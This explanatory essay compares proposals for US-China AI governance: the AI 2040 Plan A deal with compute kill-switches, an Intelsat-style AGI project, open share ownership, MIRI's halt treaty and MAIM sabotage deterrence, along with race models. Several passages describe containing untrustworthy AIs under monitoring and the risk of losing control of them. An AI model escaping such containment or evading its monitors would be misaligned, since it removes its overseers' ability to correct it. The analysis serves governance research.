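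The AI Futures Project answered that surveillance would be worse under every alternative it had considered except a complete shutdown of AI development, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how they used it. It added that Plan A would still work tolerably well with more private computing and without the ban on downloadable models. This is a substantial offer that would improve the plan, but it does not solve the problem of enforcement. Each government will notice if the other hides a training run, but neither loses anything if the other reads its own citizens' messages, so a deal can benefit both governments at the expense of the people they govern. Another participant in the discussion asked why China would agree to a version with privacy protections when one without them was available.

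### A rising ceiling, then a pause

Once the data centers are transparent, the two governments agree on a limit to how capable an AI anyone may build. In the early 2030s, both raise this limit at the same rate, while existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models within it.

Plan A calls for most of this progress to come from more chips, and little of it from better algorithms. Kokotajlo gives three reasons. First, people can destroy a chip but cannot uninvent an algorithm. Second, a larger version of a familiar system is likely to be only slightly more dangerous, while the methods that kept the old system safe may fail on a new kind of system. Third, the safest design may be inefficient, and a world with plenty of chips could run a trustworthy AI even if it needed ten times as much computing power as an untrustworthy one.

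In the mid-2030s, the US and China pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts. Safety at this stage does not depend on the AIs being trustworthy. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, operators keep them in data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious. Millions or billions of these systems then work on making more powerful AI safe. If they succeed, around 2040 governments give AI the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, while human leaders continue to make policy. After that, the treaty no longer depends on every future US president and Chinese leader choosing to keep it.

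Alexander's main argument against a fifty-year pause is that agreements between rivals don't last. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until someone could train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, and at that point no inspector could find it. Kokotajlo says the group's modeling also supported a pause of about ten years, but that he would lengthen it if safety research went badly.

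Even with the pause, China could avoid one kind of defeat and still lose economically. If the two economies began at the same size and the American one grew by 150 percent a year while China's grew by 100 percent, the American economy would be about nine times as large after a decade. So both countries confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that the other can monitor, and they cap growth at one doubling a year by issuing a limited number of tradable permits for compute. Even with the cap, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone else lives on a citizen's dividend. The dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

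A cap like this reassures China by limiting American growth. Washington would have to tell voters that it had promised Beijing to keep their economy from growing as fast as it could. With growth at 100 percent a year, voters might not mind. But every year the cap binds, some American company will be able to say exactly how much money it is losing because of a treaty with China.

### What other countries get

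The deal begins between the United States and China, and over a year or two it grows into a body called the Consortium. Other countries that join follow the rules and in return get data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but not much of a vote. Alexander thinks their membership "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Kokotajlo thinks they have to join, since several are building AI or control parts of the chip supply chain. Kokotajlo's view fits the plan's own numbers better, because by 2040 countries other than the United States and China have 45 percent of the compute, and a bloc of that size could wreck the deal by leaving.

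AI 2040: Plan A predicts that the United States would extend its citizen's dividend to foreigners as a kind of foreign aid, but pay them less than Americans. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is the group's prediction of what an American government would realistically give. He would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

If a war over Taiwan ended the deal in 2035, both countries would own far more chips than they did in 2029, so they could race to superintelligence far faster than if they had never signed. To address this risk, AI 2040: Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each side can disable the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down. This resembles an earlier proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them.

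Only chips built after the deal are at risk. Each country keeps its older stock, or an equivalent amount, in what the plan calls cold storage. The new chips work only while the rival country keeps sending them a code, so if China stops sending codes, new American chips stop working. As a cruder backup, in case a clever engineer finds a way around the codes, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, next door to China, and China builds its own in Canada. If relations break down, each army can seize the other country's data centers. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy their own chips first to prevent their capture. He considers this much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in Northern Virginia, where many American data centers are now.

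One reader put Mongolia's entire electricity supply at about 2 gigawatts, roughly twice what a single large training run had used. The AI Futures Project replied that builders would add new power plants along with the data centers. If Canadians object to hosting a Chinese facility that soldiers might storm, Kokotajlo would find another country, and he expects several to volunteer for the money and influence. A host would also gain the power to destroy the facility, which would complicate the talks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) accepts that some American AI infrastructure can go abroad and examines which parts, to which countries and on what conditions. An American review of that kind seems very unlikely to choose a site because the Chinese army could reach it.

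### The chips nobody finds

AI 2040: Plan A assumes that China will cheat. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party hides a data center beneath a hydroelectric dam, where it can draw power without attracting attention, and fills it with smuggled chips. The AI Futures Project gives this data center the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Inspectors are supposed to miss 1.5 percent of each country's chips. If China begins with 8 percent of the world's compute, that would be about 240,000 chips, roughly half the number in the hidden data center.

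AI 2040: Plan A estimates that such a covert project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, even though the leading companies were only about a year away when the deal began and the project can read everyone's published research. It would take this long because the project has so little computing power. About half of the world's chips were doing AI research in 2029, which gave the open projects some 200 times as much computing power as the one under the dam.

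The estimate depends on how much compute speeds up research. Forethought reports that Plan A expects ten times as much compute to make an intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of AI improving AI, about five times as fast. If the same holds in reverse, a project with 200 times less compute would take about 40 times as long, or 40 years if the leaders needed one. Published research would shorten this considerably, which is presumably how Plan A arrives at something over a decade. But if ten times less compute made research only half as fast, the covert project would need about five years, even without using published research. Nobody has measured this effect at anything like this scale, and a plan with a decade-long pause depends on it being large.

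Kokotajlo tells people who fear small secret projects that if 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the giant open data centers could do it in a few months, so anyone who believes that should be terrified of the present race. If progress instead needs enormous amounts of compute, he argues, it will be slow enough to govern. Fast progress would give both governments more to fear from racing, which is a good reason to want a deal. But it would also give them more to gain from cheating, so the deal would be no easier to enforce.

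A related worry is that someone will discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that it needs no data center. One reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, as the United States once restricted knowledge of radar. The AI Futures Project was open to the idea but thought that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could each secretly use a discovery that only they knew about. AI 2040: Plan A considers it very likely that someone would detect the project under the dam, and it expects reliable lie detectors to settle the question by 2040.

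### Disputes short of destruction

The treaty does not specify how the two governments would settle a disagreement. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign treaties largely to avoid this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure whose results are supposed to differ from what raw power would dictate. Two governments about to give each other the power to shut down their economies would want to know what steps come before using it. The critic asks whether the plan is to rely on regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

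The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even an unstructured deal would be a significant improvement on the status quo. That may well be true, but the critic was also asking whether governments would sign, and a deal that would be good for the world can still look reckless to the officials who must approve it. The critic suspects that the structure was left open because any voting rule that suited Washington would tend to displease Beijing.

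The rules could also fail gradually if possible violations go unpunished. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, while the model also seems a little smarter. A 200-person American agency, also handling complaints about biased models and a data center that harms fish, takes weeks to ask India about it. By then companies in Europe and America have copied the method and nothing terrible has happened, so everyone lets it go. Months later a safety test gives a worrying result, and an American president has to decide whether to threaten war over it. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half this way, but was much more confident in their ability to count chips and factories.

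The critic also worries that a government could use the switch for other reasons. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips. Or an unstable American president might use the switch in a trade dispute. The critic adds that radar can show whether a nuclear missile is in the air, but governments would have to learn of an intelligence explosion from experts, who often disagree. Kokotajlo answers that the switch is supposed to hurt whoever uses it, so nobody would use it over a tariff. This deters a government that expects to lose about as much as its rival, but does much less to deter one that expects to lose less. The critic's China example is less worrying because China would also lose ground in the race for superintelligence. With the new chips gone, each country would fall back on its cold storage, where the United States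 holds ten times as much as China.

### Dry tinder

Forethought argues that the longer the deal lasts, the faster the intelligence explosion will be if the deal fails. This is because compute keeps growing during the pause while the governments hold back dangerous algorithms.

| If the deal breaks in | Compute, relative to 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
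|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100× | about 25× | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000× | about 600× | less than a day |

The speeds follow from the rule in AI 2040: Plan A that ten times the compute makes the intelligence explosion five times as fast. A defector could also immediately start using a library of published but forbidden techniques. Because the plan lets more companies and countries catch up, more of them could defect in this way.

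Compute destruction is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought doubts it would. Inspectors might need several days to be sure of a violation, and by then the explosion could be over. The defector could copy its new models elsewhere before its data centers were destroyed, or fly in troops to defend them. Once Europe had advanced AI too, China would be able to reach some European data centers that the US could not, so the US would have to trust China to destroy them.

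Forethought's greatest doubt is whether either country would actually destroy the other's compute in response to a defection. Fear of retaliation stops countries from striking first with nuclear weapons, but here it would stop them from punishing a cheat. If the United States defected, China could destroy American data centers and lose its own, or leave them alone and keep its own. China would also have to destroy the robots and factories that could soon replace the chips, and by the late 2030s these would make up most of the physical economy. Even after doing so, China would end up even further behind the United States in compute.

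Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He describes a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI, companies that say they have found a safe path to superintelligence, and a Chinese government that is worried, but not enough to ruin its own economy. The United States bets that China won't act on its threats and goes ahead. He argues that this is still better than today's race because there would have been years of safety research, and other countries would have held back only if the danger seemed fairly low.

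The problem with this reply is that the danger could be high but seem low. Kokotajlo says elsewhere in the same interview that Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI they believe is safe. If officials can make that mistake, a threat that works only when they are frightened enough gives little protection against it. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheating country's data centers without human approval. That would make the threat credible, but few governments would accept those terms in a treaty meant to prevent losing control of AI.

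A more promising alternative is to reverse the plan and freeze the number of chips while letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal broke down, countries would first have to build more chips, which takes years. But better algorithms would leak to covert projects more easily, and the AI might be harder to understand. Forethought isn't sure which version is safer, but recommends starting with the freeze because governments could lift it later, whereas few would agree to demolish existing data centers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours he would be very happy with a chip freeze. The freeze seems the better place to begin, since nobody yet knows whether inspectors could detect a violation within days or whether a president would act on what they found.

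### The authors' own odds

AI 2040: Plan A puts the chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopt the plan, the chance of total catastrophe is about 15 percent, and he compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He expects more political options to open up as AI becomes more alarming, noting that an alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union was unthinkable until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. That is a fair point, but the threat from AI may be harder to recognize than an invasion.

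His group has also played about ten games that begin with the two governments already interested in such a deal. On average these went much better than its other games, but not all went well. In about two of them, players limited compute without opening up research and made little progress on safety, and then a new American administration lifted the limits. In another, the AIs were safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi, which left both leaders better off than they would have been without a deal.

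Since the release, Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, because Beijing would take the offer more seriously from a government that had already accepted some of the sacrifice. For example, Washington could require AI companies to spend 80 percent of their computing power on customers and 20 percent on research and training. He guesses that research and training now take about half. He expects this rule to slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent. It would also slow China, since Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. The United States could start right away, which matters because the deal in the scenario starts in 2029, and Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

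## What do a shared AI project, a halt and a sabotage threat offer instead?

Plan A would have the United States and China develop AI side by side, each able to disable the other's chips. At least four other proposals are meant to avoid an unrestrained race, and they differ greatly in what they offer a rival.

| Design | Who is in | What they gain | What holds it together | What a rival outside would do |
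|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned project | The United States and eight allies, with others free to buy in | Profits and some votes | Voting rules, kill switches, shared control of the chip supply | Stop its most advanced work for a small payment, or race on without AI trade |
| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Dividends and some votes | Property law | Keep its own AI program, with or without shares |
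| Halt | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Protection from catastrophe, and the AI they already have | Inspections, with force as a last resort | Lose access to AI chips and risk attack |
| Mutual sabotage | Any country able to wreck a rival's project | Confidence that no rival will dominate them | Fear of losing the project | Nobody is outside, since no one has to sign |

The halt and the sabotage threat are designed for rivals. The jointly owned project is a good bargain for allies but probably a poor one for China. Open global investment could benefit China too, but it requires nothing from China in return.

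### Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces it to the space race. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. In May he promised Congress a moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States was behind in crewed flight but well ahead in communications satellites. Officials expected that if they did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a private network for rich countries, which would earn the United States little goodwill in other countries.

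In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Members put up capital and paid for what they used. In exchange they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions.

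Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it telephoned abroad. The United States could also count its long domestic calls, to places like Hawaii, and started with 60.1 percent. New members would dilute that share, but never below 50.5 percent, so the United States could always block a decision. It could not make the most important decisions alone, because these needed another 12.5 percent of the votes from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, that extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, the members agreed unanimously on most things.

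Both sides did better than they would have without a deal. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realized that they couldn't build one. When France and Germany launched Europe's first communications satellite in 1974, they used an American rocket. The United States could have gone ahead alone, since COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before anyone signed. But imposing a system on the world would have made poor propaganda, and the system needed ground stations in other countries.

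The Americans promised to renegotiate later in exchange for a quick agreement on favorable terms. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Americans wanted control mainly over the early decisions, above all the choice of satellites that stay over one spot on the Earth, which poor countries could use with cheaper ground stations. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, ended COMSAT's management by 1979 and made more room for regional systems.

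The Soviet Union had no part in Intelsat's founding talks. The Americans avoided the United Nations partly because they feared Moscow would use it to stall. The Soviets launched their own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed tiny. So Intelsat was win-win among allies, and it also gave the United States a victory over its rival. When the Cold War ended, that reason for supporting Intelsat disappeared. Regional satellites and fiber-optic cables were already taking its customers, and in 2001 it became a private company.

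### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill has drafted a treaty on this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, so that China might be more willing to join.

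The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

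The nine founders together hold 67 percent, just over two-thirds, so if they agree among themselves, no other vote matters. Companies can own shares but cannot vote them. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent. It would then have two-thirds by itself, and only the need for the founders' consent would restrain it. MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves out the consent requirement, which looks like a slip, but in this scenario the other founders would be unable to block the United States.

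Members would have to stop training frontier models on their own. Anyone who wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations would need the project's permission and would have to accept checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit comes from this monopoly and from how hard it would be for any one country to turn it into a dictatorship. A project without competitors could pause for a few months whenever the work became dangerous. But first it has to get far ahead, so he wants it to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which to Beijing would look very much like the race the project is supposed to replace.

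European governments could accept a junior position in Intelsat in 1964 because they expected to catch up and bargain again. The allies can't count on that, because a country that controls AGI might never have to bargain again. MacAskill's treaty also provides for a renegotiation, within five years of AGI or by 2045, but by then the United States might have seized the data centers. He would therefore put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches. If it proves technically feasible, he would also encrypt the finished models and split them among the founders, so that nobody could run one without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

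MacAskill argues that Washington would have reason to accept a shared AI project because the United States would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, or to sell them to China. He admits that such threats are far outside current politics, and expects that to change only if governments come to believe AGI is close. The allies have more bargaining power than they had over satellites. As Forethought points out, the United States needed no foreign technology to build those, but for advanced chips it depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. That should make the agreement fairer but slower to negotiate.

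China would have three options. It could join and buy shares, but the founders could outvote it on everything. It could stay out but stop training frontier models, which would put it "in good standing". It could then buy access to the project's AI and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get part of the 10 percent of the profits set aside for such countries. MacAskill would divide half of that share equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive a little under 1 percent of the profits. Its third option would be to keep racing and lose all AI-related trade with the members.

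A government that expected to lose the race badly might take the 1 percent, though it would care far more about the promise to respect its sovereignty. It would also have to trust a project in which its main rival holds most of the shares. MacAskill concedes that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but he thinks it less feasible. His own proposal is therefore win-win for the founders, but China gains only if it already expects to lose badly.

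### Selling shares to everyone

Open global investment is a proposal to include rivals without creating a new international organization. One or more AI companies, probably American, would sell shares to investors worldwide and operate under rules set by the host government. Foreign governments, including China's, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. This is close to what exists now, which is much of its appeal if there is little time to build anything else.

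Advocates of worldwide share ownership say that it would be fairer than it sounds. A project owned by the American government would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. They compare the options using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. An American government project scores about 0.96, even if every American benefits equally. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is more equal, but under either option most people would own almost nothing of the most valuable technology there is. Taxing the profits in many countries would spread the gains somewhat further.

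Owning shares would not necessarily bring control. One version has three kinds of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anybody could buy the first kind. The company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, so China could collect large dividends but have little say in the company's decisions.

The arrangement would rely on property law. The American government would pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Rich and powerful people in many countries, including the United States, would own shares and fight to protect them. The company could also place data centers abroad, so that other governments could seize them if Washington broke its word. Multinational companies have long relied on protections like these, but never for an asset that could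 decide a war.

Advocates of foreign shareholding accept that rivals would probably keep their own AI programs. They expect it to make a rival's program a little smaller or less urgent, and they suggest it might help persuade a rival not to race if racing came to look extremely dangerous. This argument has some merit, because a government that holds back risks being left behind, and it would need less trust in its rival to take that risk if it would still receive dividends. But a country can't defend itself with dividends, and the United States could still refuse to export its best systems to the countries whose citizens paid for them.

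The larger weakness is that China would receive its dividends whether or not it held back. Open global investment is win-win in the way ordinary trade between rivals is, since both sides gain without promising to stop doing anything. Even so, it would be hard to win support for it in Washington. Critics of Nvidia's chip sales to China would surely object to the Chinese state owning a fifth of an American AGI company.

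### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text of a treaty to prevent anyone from building it, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and other countries would sign up to the same rules.

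| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from exceptions for safe uses |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

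The upper limit is a thousand times lower than MacAskill's, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for the same results.

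The agreement also covers chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so somebody with the largest exempt cluster could do harmless work, but anything banned would take a long time.

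The most controversial part is a ban on research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training over many small sites, and designing better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way around it. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would not have to report it. A single discovery can cut the computing needed faster than this trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by about a factor of seven.

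To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organizations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so enforcement may be more feasible than it sounds. But Scher and colleagues accept that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a quite different approach to AI would be hard to catch.

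Signatories could keep using their existing AI models, including those above the new limit. Data centers could stay privately owned and chip factories could keep running, under inspection. Companies could still develop specialized AI for uses such as self-driving cars and drug discovery. Countries that refused to sign would generally be unable to buy AI chips.

The main gain is protection from a catastrophe, rather than a benefit that the two sides would divide. If both governments fear that catastrophe enough, this is the clearest win-win between rivals among the four designs. Otherwise it is a bad bargain, particularly for the United States, which would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction should be reason enough, but they say neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They also lay out a series of smaller steps, starting with transparency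 measures and building up to the full treaty.

A halt by only the United States and China would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well, some other country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the coalition would deny outsiders chips and, where necessary, impose sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, against a country trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never signed the agreement. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. Outsiders would also be safer from superintelligence, but some would join mainly to avoid the penalties for staying out.

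If one government suspects a secret site, the draft treaty lets inspectors go there within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously. Since the council begins with just the United States and China, each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Protective actions need no advance approval, so an American president who suspected a hidden Chinese data center might find it easier under the treaty to bomb it than to inspect it. Each country would have its own spies, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but letting either government insist on an inspection would be safer.

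The agreement also gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so it was enough to check that nobody was training new ones. Once AI can do that research well, inspectors will also have to monitor what existing systems are doing, which is much more intrusive. Since that assessment, companies have been handing more of their research to AI.

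### A threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a voluntary halt would be ineffective because militaries want the very capabilities it would forbid, and each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. They expect *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) to restrain governments instead. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, because they would be in danger whether that country succeeded or lost control of the AI. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter every country from trying.

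The possible attacks escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is roughly the situation already, because data centers are large, visible and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

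They deny that they are calling for attacks, just as analysts of nuclear deterrence were not calling for nuclear war. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs customer-service chatbots. Plan A's compute destruction turns a similar threat into a treaty obligation.

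MAIM changes the no-deal outcome but doesn't give anyone a share of anything. In the earlier example, where the prize is worth 10 and each country loses 2 by racing, sabotage that stopped both from winning would leave each expecting −2 without a deal. Any division of the prize is better than that. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that reluctant states may be "pressured through deterrence into stabilizing win-win arrangements". The term is correct, but only in the sense that both sides do better than if the threat were carried out, as when a robbery victim hands over money to avoid being hurt.

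Much of the criticism concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, since everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, and on near-certain retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the role of retaliation into a formula. Let V be what a country gains from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance that it destroys the enemy's weapons, I the cost of the attempt and D the damage if the enemy strikes back. Striking pays only if

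V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. If making it means a loss of 1, and retaliation after a failure means a further loss of 100, the prize has to be worth more than 910 to justify the attempt. If the loss from retaliation is 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 9,010. Waiting is therefore safer when the war would be worse.

A race to AGI lacks this protection. The winner need not fear retaliation, because its rival can no longer hurt it. And if the leader loses control of its AI, the country that waited suffers too. So, unlike in the nuclear case, a worse catastrophe does not make waiting safer.

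Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never relied on retaliation. The rival acts first, while the project is still vulnerable, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. This answers the objection about second strikes, but it makes timing much more important. Unlike retaliation, which can wait until after a nuclear explosion, preventing a superintelligence requires a government to know how far along the other side is.

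It may be very hard to know when a rival has crossed a red line that would justify sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them, and it doubts that the threats would be credible. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) similarly argues that countries cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at AI research carried out entirely by AI. MIRI's David Abecassis worries that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary.

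They also think that a vague red line can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. But everybody would notice if the American power grid went down, while a company that stopped using human researchers might look much the same from outside. With AI, both governments could therefore be unsure whether anyone had crossed the line, as well as how the other would respond.

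Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a simpler problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that tried would lose more than its project. It would have to spend heavily on defenses, which would show everyone that it meant to dominate them and so justify harsher measures.

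This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies mostly on the harsher measures. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that making AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage would leave only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such worries that the race itself creates the danger, with or without their proposals. They think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war to watching a rival win. They have a point, since governments would spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects even if nobody had named the practice. That is a reason to prefer MAIM to an unregulated race, but the halt and Plan A are also meant to be better than such a race.

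Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that both countries will grow richer from ordinary AI, relax a little, and eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, negotiating how to divide the benefits. By then MAIM would include inspections and shared off-switches, much like a treaty. MIRI's treaty already includes sabotage, so the two camps disagree mainly about the order. MIRI would start with an agreement and keep force in reserve, while Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept serious inspections until the threat of sabotage gave them a reason to. Until inspections began, each government would have to decide whether to attack a data center it had not inspected.

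## When is restraint in each side's own interest?

Plan A and the halt would last only as long as each government believed that restraint served it better than continuing development. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when that belief would be correct. These models are most useful for finding out which beliefs a deal depends on and how far those beliefs could shift before the deal failed. Nobody can use them to predict what Washington or Beijing will do, because nobody can measure their inputs.

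### Cutting corners to win

Most of the later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

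A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 in a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.4 ahead of the second team. The second team has nothing to lose, so it will cut its safety as far as it must to get in front. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.4, because at that point the second team could catch up only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would be 0.8 and the chance of disaster would be 20 percent.

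Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, with a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more hostility make disaster more likely in this model, and more information can too. Two hostile teams that don't know how capable either of them is take full precautions, because a small cut in safety probably won't decide the race. Once they know they are close, each can see exactly how much it would gain from a cut, so it has more reason to make one.

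This seems to be a problem for verification, since inspectors would learn how far along each country was. However, the teams in this model have no agreement to keep, so it doesn't show the effect of learning whether a rival is complying. A careful treaty could let inspectors report violations without revealing which country is ahead. Plan A's public logs would reveal both who is complying and who is ahead.

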